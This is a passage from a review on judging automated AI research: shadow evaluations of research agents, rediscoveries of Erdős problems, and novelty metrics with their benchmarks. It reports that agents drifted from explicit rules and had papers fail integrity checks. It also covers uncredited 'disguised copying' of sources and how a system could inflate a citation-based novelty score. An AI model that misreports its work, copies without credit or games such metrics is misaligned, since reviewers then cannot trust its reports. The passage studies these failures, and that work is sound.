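2. **Uncreative responses to problems.** When reviews exposed a flaw in the design, the agents added caveats or narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiment.
3. **Ineffective backtracking.** Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again.
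4. **Poor awareness of resources.** Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.
5. **Instruction drift.** They gradually stopped following explicit rules, and both papers exceeded the page limit, which alone would have led NeurIPS to reject them.

An AI reviewer built into the set-up never accepted a draft, and it warned the agents about many of the faults that the human experts later found. But the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the manuscript-only tool from ResearchArena, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight.

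A better harness might fix some of these failures. Software can enforce a page limit or restart an agent that stops early, and two-thirds of the collaborators surveyed before the experiment thought the harness might explain a failure. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. A program restarted the agent with a new review whenever it stopped with time and money left. This time the agent spent the full $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It found a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes to the data. But its experiments were again too small, and it contributed nothing new.

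Kirgis and colleagues reply that the first two agents could already start over, since they had money left and could use helper agents with no memory of the failed approach. The experts had objected mainly to the choice of experiments, not their number. This is a good answer for the harnesses they tried, but a single rerun can't rule out that another harness would help. Newer models may also do better. In *Into the Unknown*, none of Claude Opus 4.8's papers passed on integrity, while 11 of GPT-6 Astra's did.

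Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misrepresentation in Claude Opus 4.8's work, whereas the *Into the Unknown* grader failed all 15 of the model's papers on integrity. Different definitions may explain much of this gap. Kirgis and colleagues looked for results hidden or distorted to support a stronger conclusion, while the *Into the Unknown* rubric also penalises careless mismatches.

Shadow evaluations have their own sources of bias. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had already chosen their own approach to the question, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews, along with one of the two AI papers and its logs, so that others can judge the reviews.

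### Cost, coverage and blind spots

| Method | Cost | Coverage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | A few hours from each reviewer | Any paper that a conference will consider | Faults in the code; failed attempts that nobody submitted |
| AI reviewer, manuscript only | Very low | Any number of papers | Anything the text omits; the difference between good and average papers |
| AI reviewer with code and logs | Low, but higher than for the manuscript alone | Papers with saved files | Work that left no record; whether the result matters |
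| Scientists' rubric | Expert time to set the conditions, then about half an hour of automatic grading per submission | Questions with a rubric, 15 so far | Faults and merits that nobody listed |
| Shadow evaluation | Days of expert time and thousands of dollars per run | Two questions so far | Good work that takes an approach the graders dislike; how the agent does on other questions |

Automatic comparison with the files can flag papers with likely mismatches. People can then confirm the faults and read the most promising of the remaining papers. Expert reading is still needed because a paper can accurately report a badly designed experiment. If an agent tests its method only on hand-picked examples, the conclusion may be wrong even if every number in the paper matches the right file.

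## What originality means and how rediscoveries come to light

An automated system can run sound experiments, report every number accurately and still present a result that somebody published decades ago. The only way to find out is to compare the output with earlier work, and the answer depends on which work the comparison covers and up to what date.

### New compared with what

Novelty is relative to a reference set, so adding items to the set can turn a novel output into a rediscovery, but never the reverse. In the parcel example, program C reserves a corner of each van for awkward shapes, which no published method does. If a haulage firm already uses the same trick privately, C is novel relative to the literature but not relative to everything in use.

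Whether a result is original also depends on its date. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) contains open research problems and a separate set of solved ones for testing rediscovery. It moved four problems from the open list to the solved set after other people solved them in 2026. Once the first solution to a problem has appeared, a proof that would previously have been new counts as a rediscovery.

Judging originality also requires deciding when two items have the same content, which caused trouble in a well-known case from materials science. In 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made dozens of new inorganic compounds. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined all 43 products and concluded that none was new. A common problem was that the predictions gave each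 element its own positions in the crystal, whereas different elements can share positions in real crystals. When sharing was allowed, the supposedly new compound was often a known one. A database search for the predicted structure could therefore find no match even though chemists already knew the substance.

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. A pupil who notices unaided that 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 is a square, and that the pattern continues, has had a psychologically creative idea, though mathematicians have known it since antiquity. Only historically creative ideas add to a field's knowledge. But a rediscovery is still evidence that an automated research system can work out such results, provided the system didn't copy it from its training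 data.

Patent law has separate tests for novelty and non-obviousness. An invention lacks novelty if a single earlier disclosure contains every element. It is obvious if a person with ordinary skill in the field would have arrived at it from what was already known, and an examiner may combine several earlier documents to show this. Program D, which changes one constant in C from 0.30 to 0.31, would be novel but obvious. Originality, as defined at the start, also excludes unacknowledged copying. That condition matters most when the source is outside the reference set, as unpublished manuscripts usually are.

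### Four routes to a known result

When an output matches earlier work, the match alone doesn't show how it came about.

| Route | What happens | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The model reproduces something it learned in training | The earlier work predates the training cutoff, and the model can state the result without working it out |
| Retrieval | The system finds the result during the run | Logs of searches and opened files |
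| Independent rederivation | The system works the result out without the earlier version | The earlier work is too recent for the training data, the logs show no search, and the steps differ |
| Disguised copying | The output takes the substance of a source, changes the wording and omits the credit | The steps match one by one, including choices that the problem did not force |

Disguised copying can begin when a system recalls or retrieves a result, and it requires no intent to deceive. If the system names the source, it has done a useful literature search instead.

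*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester et al., 2025) describes an unusually clear case of rederivation. It involves gradient descent, a method that looks for a function's lowest point by taking repeated steps downhill. A recent paper had examined how large the steps can be if each one must lower the function by no more than the step before. Its first version proved that step sizes up to 1/L always meet this condition, where L is a bound on how quickly the slope can change, and that step sizes above 1.75/L can violate it. The second version proved that all step sizes up to 1.75/L meet the condition.

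Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version of the paper and asked for a better bound. After about 17 minutes, it returned a correct proof for steps up to 1.5/L. The paper was too recent to be in the model's training data, and Bubeck found no web search in the reasoning record. The proof also differed from the one in the second version. The weaker bound is further evidence that the model didn't copy that version, because copying would presumably have given 1.75/L.

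Evidence of independence is weaker when the person writing the prompts knows the answer. In the same collection, the physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a rotating black hole. He had recently derived them himself, in a paper the model could not access. The model wrongly answered that there were none beyond trivial ones. It succeeded only after he gave it a simpler equation with the same symmetry structure. A record of the run should therefore include the user's hints as well as any searches.

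Training cutoffs can rule out recall of a particular solution. Epoch AI (2026) built a benchmark from 68 mathematical problems that were open in August 2026. By late October, 17 of them had been solved. No model it had tested had a published cutoff later than June, so none could have learned those solutions in training. The models could still have learned an older solution that nobody had connected with the problem.

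The same objection applies to a stronger argument by Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues (2026), in *AI Discovery in Combinatorics*. They collected 29 open problems and reasoned that the solutions cannot be in any training data because nobody knows them. That holds only if the literature search used to classify the problems as open missed no existing solutions. The argument also goes out of date quickly, since solutions to two of the problems appeared while the paper was in preparation.

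Readers who are not looking for disguised copying have trouble spotting it. In *All That Glitters Is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-generated research documents rather than rate their novelty. The experts judged that 24% either paraphrased an existing paper, matching its method step by step, or borrowed substantially from existing work. The documents did not credit these sources, and automatic plagiarism detectors were poor at catching the copying.

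People told to look for overlap may be too ready to find it. Gupta and Pruthi therefore had the researchers who wrote the source papers confirm each case, although researchers may also be inclined to see their own ideas in other people's work. The study is good evidence that a novelty rating can miss a close match. It is weaker evidence of how the matches arose, because a model might reach a fairly standard method without having learned it from that particular paper.

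### Claims and corrections on the Erdős problems

The largest public record of AI rediscoveries concerns the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, began listing them on a website in 2023. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the list contained 565 solved and 652 open problems by August 2026.

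The label "open" is only weak evidence here that a problem is unsolved. As *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) explains, it means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and found none. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found ten "open" problems whose solutions were already in the literature.

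Anyone can claim a solution by posting it on the problem's page. Other users then check the argument, sometimes with a Lean proof, and ask whether it answers the question Erdős meant. Volunteers also search for earlier proofs, and a wiki set up by Terence Tao recorded the results. An entry could change category if someone found earlier work.

Erdős Problem 333, about sums of sets of whole numbers, shows how quickly a rediscovery can come to light. On Christmas morning in 2025, the Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto posted a proof that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. They believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that a 1977 paper by Erdős had settled the question. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second time this had happened to him, and asked everyone on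 the site to search the literature more carefully.

*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts the entries in the wiki's final data, from 30 June 2026. The rows below cover solutions listed on the wiki as having no significant human involvement.

| Comparable earlier literature | Problems | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| None identified | 57 | 61 |
| Identified after the AI's solution | 24 | 25 |
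| Known beforehand | 37 | 38 |

The "Problems" column counts each problem once per row of this table, while the "Entries" column counts every line in the wiki, so a problem listed twice counts as two entries. If no problem appears in both of the first two rows, 81 solutions had no known precedent when they appeared, and people later found comparable literature for 24 of them (30%). That share can only rise as people find more earlier work.

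Jiang and colleagues point out that the wiki mixes full solutions with partial, incorrect and unverified ones, so the 57 are not all confirmed new theorems. The wiki also doesn't record how many problems people tried without success, so the table gives no success rate.

Few other fields have volunteers who check claims this closely. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, examined 32,944 mathematics papers posted between 1 March and 20 August 2026. In papers that disclosed a substantive AI contribution, they found 717 entries for named open problems, 510 of which the papers described as fully resolved. A language model took these labels from the papers' own descriptions, so the figures count claims whether or not they are correct or new.

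### Thirteen problems from seven hundred

In the most detailed study of AI rediscoveries on Bloom's list, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, an agent built on Google's Gemini, on the 700 problems marked open in December 2025. Its built-in verifier kept 212 answers as possibly correct. The team reached a definite verdict on 200 of these, finding 137 fundamentally wrong and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős intended. The other 50 relied on a misreading or a faulty statement, which often made the problem trivial.

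The hardest part was finding out whether somebody had already published a solution and whether each answer addressed the intended problem. Checking the proofs was easier. At one stage the team counted nine new solutions. The first public version reported five, along with eight problems whose solutions were already in the literature. The revised version of 5 February 2026 reports four new solutions and nine already in the literature. The count of new solutions fell each time because of questions about the literature, not errors in the mathematics.

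| Classification in the revised version | Problems |
|---|---|
| First known solution | 2 |
| First known solution to one part of the problem | 2 |
| Correct solution found independently, with an earlier one discovered later | 4 |
| Published solution located by the agent | 5 |

Feng and colleagues judged that none of the four seemingly new solutions would justify a research paper on its own and that, given the existing literature, some were at the level of student exercises. One solution followed immediately from published theorems, so it may be novel without being original. The best of the four, for problem 1051, used a classical idea but did not appear to follow any earlier human argument directly.

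For the four independent rediscoveries, the team searched the agent's logs to check that it had not taken the solution from the earlier source. In problem 659, the agent reached essentially the same construction as a 2014 blog post, but the logs showed that it had never opened the post.

Problem 1089 is less clear. A remark in a 1981 paper had already answered it, though its authors seemed unaware that they had settled a question of Erdős's. The agent never opened that paper, but its reasoning mentioned that paper's sequel many times. By the team's definition this was an independent rediscovery, yet they thought it was very likely "subconscious plagiarism", meaning that the model reproduced knowledge from its training without attribution.

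Agreement between systems also does not show whether they worked out a result themselves or had seen it before. For problem 397, Aletheia and a combination of GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a proof system from the company Harmonic, separately found the same simple counterexample. The problem turned out to be a variant of one from a 2012 selection test for the Chinese olympiad team, and both systems might have learned the counterexample there. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than usual that the counterexample is easy to find.

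In cases like these, the logs can show that the model didn't look up the earlier solution, but it may still have recalled it from training. A direct test would be to train the same model without the earlier source and check whether it still finds the solution. That would be far too expensive for a single theorem, and it would also require finding and removing every paraphrase of the source. When a solution is short and older than the training cutoff, there may be no practical way to tell whether the model recalled it or rederived it.

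### Problem 728 and the limits of a failed search

Within days of the mistake over problem 333, Barreto and Price again used GPT-5.2 Pro to get a solution to problem 728. Aristotle produced a Lean proof, and this time nobody found an earlier solution.

The problem concerns factorials, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. It asks how large the gap a + b − n can be when

a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!

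For example, a = 7, b = 5 and n = 10 give a gap of 2. The left side is then 604,800, which divides the right side, 7,257,600, exactly 12 times. The AI proof shows that the gap can grow in proportion to the logarithm of n even when a and b are both kept well below n to exclude easy examples.

In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan (2026) rewrote the Lean proof as ordinary mathematics and compared it with earlier work. One user of the site had searched the literature, and Tao had found further related papers. The closest work included results by Erdős himself and by Carl Pomerance, who had shown that for any fixed k, n + k divides (2n)!/(n!)² for almost all n. The new proof uses similar methods but lets k grow with n, and it must show that a product of k consecutive numbers, divided by k!, divides the same ratio. After an early version of Sothanaphan's account appeared, Pomerance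 extended his method to obtain similar results.

The theorem therefore appears to be new, but its originality can be disputed. Barreto stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work. Pomerance's extension suggests that a specialist could have taken the same step, though he took it only after the AI proof had shown that there was a result to find.

Nor does the failed search prove that the theorem is new. Let q be the chance that an earlier solution exists, and s the chance that a search finds it if it does. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that one exists is

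q(1 − s) / (1 − qs)

Suppose that 60 of 100 such problems have an earlier solution and that a search finds 80% of those solutions. The search identifies 48, so 12 of the remaining 52 problems (23%) have an earlier solution that it missed. A second search lowers this figure if it covers different sources or uses different terms, but it adds little if it misses the same papers for the same reasons.

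People can miss an earlier solution because it is only a passing remark, as in problem 1089, or a special case of a more general theorem that never mentions the problem. They can also miss it because it is older than the question. In 1947, decades before Erdős posed problem 707, Marshall Hall published an example that settles it. Feng and colleagues find it plausible that people had already discovered all the AI solutions without a known precedent, but had thought them too minor to publish. If so, those solutions are new to the published literature, though some people already knew them.

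### New theorem, uncredited ideas

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number is at most n raised to a power that approaches 1 as n grows. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture by constructing sets of points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, for some fixed ε above zero.

In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians checked and simplified OpenAI's proof. One of them, Melanie Matchett Wood, objected that OpenAI's paper did not properly cite a history of closely related ideas. When human authors leave out such work, she wrote, colleagues assume they didn't know it, because professional norms require authors to cite whatever influenced them. That assumption doesn't hold for a model that is in some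 sense familiar with all of the earlier work.

The missing references don't make the theorem a rediscovery. The proof uses number fields, which extend the ordinary fractions by adding solutions of equations. A field's degree measures the size of the extension. Researchers had already used infinite sequences of these fields to pack spheres and design error-correcting codes. But Alon and colleagues say that letting the degree grow without limit is a new ingredient in counting points that lie exactly one unit from the origin.

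Another of the nine, Timothy Gowers, suggests a way to measure how far a proof is from being obvious. Imagine giving an expert a hint of k bits, after which the expert needs time t to reconstruct the proof. An expert without the hint could try all 2ᵏ possible hints, so the difficulty is roughly

2ᵏ + t

for the hint that makes this total smallest. A one-bit hint adds only 2, while a ten-bit hint adds 1,024. Gowers would also give extra weight to hints that experts find surprising.

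For the unit-distance problem, he thinks a fairly short series of hints might be enough: look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's own arrangement of points, and try fields of increasing degree. He calls this speculation, and there is no standard way to count the bits. Still, the measure allows for degrees of obviousness, unlike the yes-or-no patent test.

The step from earlier hints to a proof may also look shorter once the proof is known. Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly tried to construct a counterexample himself, warns that it is always tempting to call a completed proof obvious. Wood believes a group with the same expertise could have found the counterexample if it had spent a similar amount of time looking for one. But most experts expected the conjecture to be true, so they had little reason to try. On her account, the original part may have been the decision to pursue an unpopular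 direction and use tools from another field.

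## Novelty metrics based on text, databases and citations

Feng and colleagues found that searching the literature on the Erdős problems was harder than checking the proofs. Experts can't search the literature for every candidate when a search loop produces thousands, so the loop's designers usually compute novelty with a formula. These formulas compare an output with a database, the nearest earlier papers, a list of known claims, usual citation patterns or a language model's beliefs.

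### Absence from a database

Software that designs molecules often receives the simplest score:

novelty = (valid molecules absent from the reference set) / (all valid molecules generated)

The reference set is usually the generator's training data. *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019) showed how easily a program can satisfy this formula. Its program, AddCarbon, takes a molecule from the training set, inserts one carbon atom at a random place in its text code, and returns the result if it is valid and not in the set. For example, adding a C to CCO, the code for ethanol, gives CCCO, the code for propanol.

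AddCarbon scored 1.000 for novelty, as its design guarantees, and 0.999 for uniqueness, the share of outputs that are not duplicates. These figures come from *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the paper. A neural network that writes molecules one character at a time scored only 0.912 for novelty, but it was the only generator to beat AddCarbon on a measure of how closely the new molecules, as a group, resemble real ones. *Genetic algorithms are strong baselines for molecule generation* (2023) repeated the test on another dataset and concluded that generating molecules is not particularly hard.

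A low score is still useful because it shows that a generator repeats its training data. *Controllable Molecular Generative Foundation Models* (2026) uses novelty and uniqueness mainly to detect such repetition. The score can also be too high when the same substance appears under two descriptions. CCO and OCC both stand for ethanol, so the software must convert every code to a standard form before looking for a match. A-Lab's supposedly new compounds were a harder case of the same problem.

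### Distance, density and known claims

A stricter score measures how close an output comes to earlier work. For a paper P and a reference set C, the simplest version is

novelty(P) = min d(P, c), over all papers c in C

where d is the distance between two embeddings, often 1 minus their cosine similarity. If C contains a copy of P, the score is 0. Yin and colleagues published a metric of this kind in 2023.

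The same distance can mean different things in different fields. In a crowded field, where most papers lie within 0.1 of one another, a paper at a distance of 0.2 stands out, but in a sparse field it may be ordinary. Density metrics correct for this. They compute the average distance from P to its k nearest papers,

D(P) = (1/k) · Σ d(P, c), over the k papers nearest to P

and rank it against the same average for papers in the neighbourhood. A percentile of 100 means that P has more empty space around it than any of them.

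Claim-based metrics don't compare whole papers. A language model splits P into short claims, and the software checks whether any earlier paper already states each one:

novelty(P) = 1 − (claims found in earlier work) / (all claims in P)

NovaScore, which Ai and colleagues published in 2025, works roughly this way.

A small example shows how far these scores can disagree. Suppose that paper P and every earlier paper make eight claims each, and that a paper's embedding has a 1 for each claim it makes and a 0 for every other claim. The cosine similarity of two papers is then the number of claims they share divided by 8.

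| The eight earlier papers in C | Nearest distance | Average distance | Share of P's claims not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each makes a different one of P's claims | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0% |
| One makes four of P's claims, the others none | 0.5 | 0.94 | 50% |
| One is a copy of P, the others share nothing with it | 0 | 0.875 | 0% |

In the first row, every claim in P is already known, but no single paper resembles P. The nearest distance is therefore close to its maximum of 1, which makes P look more novel than in the second row, where half the claims are new. The average distance ranks those two rows correctly, but it gives P the same score whether C contains a copy of P or only P's claims scattered across papers.

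The claim-based score is also the same for those two cases. That is a mistake if P was the first paper to combine the eight claims, unless the list of claims includes the combination. All three scores need a separate check of quality, because a page of nonsense is far from every earlier paper and contains only new claims.

### Unusual combinations of cited journals

A paper's reference list also gives some evidence of where its ideas come from. Uzzi, Mukerjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, looked at which journals appear together in the reference lists of 17.9 million papers. For each pair of journals they computed

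z = (observed count − expected count) / σ

A null model estimates how often the pair would occur by chance, giving the expected count and its standard deviation σ. If two journals appear together 30 times, and the null model gives an expected count of 50 with a standard deviation of 8, then z is −2.5 and the pair is unusual.

Each paper has many pairs, so their z-scores have to be summarized. A later chapter by the same team, *How Atypical Combinations of Scientific Ideas Are Related to Impact*, explains that the median z measures how conventional the paper is overall, while the 10th percentile captures its more unusual pairs. In the 1980s and 1990s, about 41% of papers had a 10th percentile below zero. Papers that combined very conventional references overall with a few unusual pairs were twice as likely as others to become highly cited, but this finding about impact doesn't establish that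 the score measures novelty.

Bornmann and colleagues tested this more directly in 2019 by comparing a version of the score with the labels that biomedical experts gave papers on the recommendation service F1000Prime. The results mostly went in the expected direction, but the link was weak. A one-standard-deviation increase in the score was associated with about 7% more "new finding" labels. In 2020, Fontana and colleagues questioned whether such scores measure novelty or just the mixing of disciplines.

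An automated system could also change this score without changing its research. Suppose a paper cites 20 journals from one field, which form 190 ordinary pairs. Adding two references to journals from unrelated fields creates 41 new pairs, all of them probably unusual. These make up 18% of the new total of 231, which is enough to lower the 10th percentile to an unusual value. A rediscovery with those two references would look novel. The score also can't be computed for a program or proof that cites nothing.

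### Bayesian surprise

Some discovery systems look for results that change a language model's assessment of a hypothesis. AutoDiscovery (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) receives a dataset but no research question. It proposes hypotheses, writes code to test them and favours lines of inquiry that have produced surprising results.

To measure surprise, the original version asks a language model n times whether a hypothesis is true, then another n times after showing it the experimental result. If the model answers "true" a times before and b times after, its average belief is

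before: (1 + a) / (2 + n)

after: (1 + a + b) / (2 + 2n)

The second formula includes the earlier answers because the model's answers tend to stop reflecting its prior belief once it receives new evidence. In one test, its belief in a hypothesis started at 0.96. After it received 25 facts for the hypothesis and 25 against, its new answers averaged 0.51, as if it had no prior belief. Combining the two sets of answers gave 0.74.

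With n = 30, a = 24 and b = 3, belief falls from 0.78 to 0.45. The original version measures this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the full distributions of belief before and after are identical and grows as they differ more. That version counts a surprise only if the average belief crosses 0.5, so a fall from 0.56 to 0.48 counts but a fall from 0.94 to 0.56 does not. A revision in February 2026 replaced the divergence with the change in average belief and gave credit in proportion to the size of that change.

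In a study of more than 500 hypotheses, people with postgraduate science degrees were surprised by 67% of those that AutoDiscovery identified as surprising. When the search instead rewarded hypotheses that a model labelled surprising when prompted directly, the figure was 11%. The 67% is probably a little too high or was calculated differently from the rest of the table, which gives 62% to 66% for people with low, medium and high familiarity with the subject, but the gap between the methods is large either way.

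Surprise is still different from novelty, because it depends on one model's beliefs. A result that specialists have known for decades counts as a surprise if the model rated the opposite as more likely. A new proof of a conjecture that everybody already believed would score close to zero. A programming error can also produce a very surprising result, although annotators judged that AutoDiscovery had correctly implemented 98% of sampled experiments on one dataset.

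The original method also measures every hypothesis against the same fixed beliefs. If an agent finds that income predicts savings in one age group, it can collect further surprises by testing other age groups. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by showing the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its belief. In runs of 200 hypotheses, the average number of surprises fell from 85.1 to 53.3. Experts agreed that earlier findings were informative for 13 of 44 supposed surprises in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

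Rewarding the search with the corrected score did not by itself produce more surprises as measured by that score. Agarwal and colleagues also had to make the search discard duplicates, skip hypotheses whose plausibility earlier findings had already raised or lowered, and prefer hypotheses unlike any tested before. Together, these changes raised the count by about 31%. The same model supplied the beliefs for both the search and the final count, so the gain does not show that experts would find the new results more surprising.

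### A benchmark that needs no novelty labels

It is hard to test a novelty metric because nobody knows the true novelty of a paper. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, got round this by changing the reference set and checking whether a paper's score moved in the right direction. With s(P, C) for the novelty of paper P against reference set C, their three axioms are:

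1. The score falls as C covers more of P's content. For example, s(P, C with a copy of P added) < s(P, C).
2. The score rises as C becomes less relevant to P. For example, s(P, papers from a distant field) > s(P, C).
3. The score falls as C moves later in time, because later papers have had more chance to include P's ideas.

Liu and Zhai drew 100 papers from each of ten areas of AI research, such as code generation and drug discovery. Each paper's reference set contained earlier work in the same area, usually well over a thousand papers. To create partial overlap, they used a language model to extract about seven claims from the paper's title and abstract and paraphrase them. They then added each paraphrased claim to the abstract of a different earlier paper, starting with the most similar one.

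The pass rate is the share of papers whose score moved in the expected direction. A score that moved at random would pass about half the time. An unchanged score counts as a failure, so an insensitive metric can have a pass rate far below half.

| Test | Nearest distance | Local density | NovaScore | The AI Scientist's check | RAG-Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy added | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
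| Paraphrased copy added | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| 25% of claims planted | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| All claims in one paper, compared with scattered | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Distant field instead of own field | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Papers cited by P removed | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Later papers, compared with the newest earlier ones | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

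The last two columns are language-model judgments, and the AI Scientist's check ran on only three of the ten areas.

### Copies, scattered claims and later papers

The embedding metrics detected almost every copy and paraphrase but were less reliable when the claims were scattered across papers, as expected from the example with eight claims. When Liu and Zhai planted a quarter of the claims, nearly all the failures of the nearest-distance metric were ties, because the minimum distance changes only if one of the altered papers is, or becomes, the nearest. The average minimum fell from 0.230 to 0.211 with a quarter of the claims planted, and only to 0.206 with all of them, because the later claims went into less similar papers, which were unlikely to become the nearest. Putting all the claims into one paper lowered the average to 0.187.

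The local density metric almost never scored a paper lower when its claims were in one place than when they were scattered. This matches the example, in which the average distance was the same for one complete copy and eight partial overlaps.

NovaScore should do best here because it compares individual claims. Its average was almost the same whether the planted claims were scattered (0.593) or together (0.594). But the average was 0.642 before any claims were planted, and planting every claim should have brought it close to zero, so NovaScore must have missed most of them. It missed even 27% of exact copies.

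OpenNovelty, a more expensive system, shows that claim-by-claim comparison can work. It uses a language model to read candidate papers and name those that undermine a paper's contributions. In tests on 100 papers from two areas, it identified every exact copy and 76% to 78% of the scattered claims, with no false alarms on 99 unaltered reference sets. It used about half a million tokens per paper, which would be costly for a loop with thousands of candidates.

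RAG-Novelty missed most copies because its language model receives the paper's title and abstract but only the average similarity and average date of the retrieved papers. One copy among ten retrieved papers changes those averages slightly, and the score stayed the same for 53% of papers. The ranking method that Si and colleagues used for their agent did lower a paper's rank after Liu and Zhai inserted a copy, but it did so about as often after they inserted an unrelated paper.

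No system reliably gave a paper a lower score against later literature than against the newest earlier papers. On average, the nearest distance was slightly larger for the later set (0.259 against 0.252), possibly because vocabulary drifts with time in both directions. This test is more open to doubt than the others because the later papers typically covered only about eight months, and many ideas take longer than that to spread. Liu and Zhai therefore looked separately at papers cited by at least one paper in their later set, but the pass rates for nearest distance and local density were still only 0.48 and 0.51. A paper can cite another without repeating its content, so the test itself may partly explain the poor results.

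### Precedents that reviewers named

Planted claims are artificial, so Liu and Zhai also looked for real cases in which a reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming earlier work. They searched the reviews of 8,294 papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023 and found 197 pairs of a disputed paper and an earlier paper that was already in their collection. They compared each disputed paper's score with and without the earlier paper in the reference set.

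The nearest-distance score fell in 50 of the 197 cases (25%) and stayed the same in the rest because some other paper was closer. The local density score fell in 34% of cases. NovaScore fell in 47 cases and rose in 47, which is what random noise would produce.

The embeddings contain some of the missing information. The precedent was typically the eighth closest paper, and Liu and Zhai estimate that a score using about 20 neighbours would respond to it in more than half the cases. A person could also read the 20 closest papers instead of relying on one distance.

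A language model audited 50 of these pairs and judged that only 86% were both real novelty disputes and linked to the right precedent. Some reviewers also meant that a paper was a small step beyond earlier work, which is a complaint about originality more than novelty. Even so, errors in 14% of the pairs can't explain a 75% failure rate.

### Agreement with reviewers' scores

Many researchers validate a novelty metric by comparing it with reviewers' ratings. In 2022 and 2023, ICLR asked reviewers to rate technical and empirical novelty separately from the overall score. For each kind of novelty, Liu and Zhai selected the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers among those on which reviewers largely agreed.

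RAG-Novelty correlated best with the ratings, at +0.69 for technical novelty and +0.58 for empirical novelty. The other systems' correlations ranged from −0.20 to +0.18. However, RAG-Novelty misses most exact copies, a flaw that this test alone does not detect.

The novelty ratings almost matched the decisions to accept or reject. In the technical sample, ICLR accepted 88 of the 100 papers with high novelty ratings and rejected 99 of the 100 with low ratings. RAG-Novelty's correlation disappeared among accepted papers alone, which Liu and Zhai take as a sign that it had been tracking quality. But 88 of the 89 accepted papers came from the high-novelty group, which left so little variation in novelty that even a perfect metric might have shown no correlation.

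Liu and Zhai got better evidence by replacing the summary of each paper's related work with that of another paper chosen at random. The correlation for technical novelty barely changed, from +0.69 to +0.68, so RAG-Novelty's ratings must have depended almost entirely on the title and abstract. Since novelty depends on the reference set, a score that doesn't depend on that set can't measure novelty, even if it agrees well with reviewers.

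The model seems unlikely to have memorized which papers ICLR accepted. Given only the title and abstract, two language models identified ICLR as the venue for at most 2% of papers. One of them also predicted acceptance almost as well from a thorough paraphrase as from the original abstract. Its predictions were apparently based on signs of quality in the content, which may also influence reviewers' novelty ratings.

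### What the axioms leave untested

Liu and Zhai describe their axioms as necessary but not sufficient, and it is easy to construct a bad metric that passes. Take any metric s and add a number that depends only on the paper, such as the length of its title:

s′(P, C) = s(P, C) + length of P's title

Every test compares two scores for the same paper, so the added number cancels and the pass rates don't change. But s′ could rank a trivial paper with a long title above a major discovery. The benchmark can show that a metric responds to earlier work, but it doesn't test whether the metric can compare different papers, which a search loop needs to choose between candidates.

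Poor results can also come from the test conditions. SemNovel, another embedding metric, draws a two-dimensional map of the literature and measures distances on it. It passed the distant-field test for only 5% of papers when it redrew the map for each reference set, as it normally does, but for at least 99% with one fixed map for all the sets. The language-model systems ran on small models such as GPT-5-nano and GPT-4o-mini, so stronger models might recognise more of the planted claims. Liu and Zhai also could not remove those models' prior knowledge of the literature.

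All the papers were about AI, and the reference sets were far smaller than the real literature. A larger set would contain more true precedents, but also many more unrelated papers that happen to be close to P.

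## Language models as judges of novelty

A novelty judge is an LLM that decides whether a research idea is new. Many idea-generating systems include one because, unlike an embedding, it can give reasons for its score. Liu and Zhai tested whether these scores respond to changes in the earlier literature. Other researchers have tested whether the scores match expert opinion and whether rewording the question changes them.

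### Choices in building a judge

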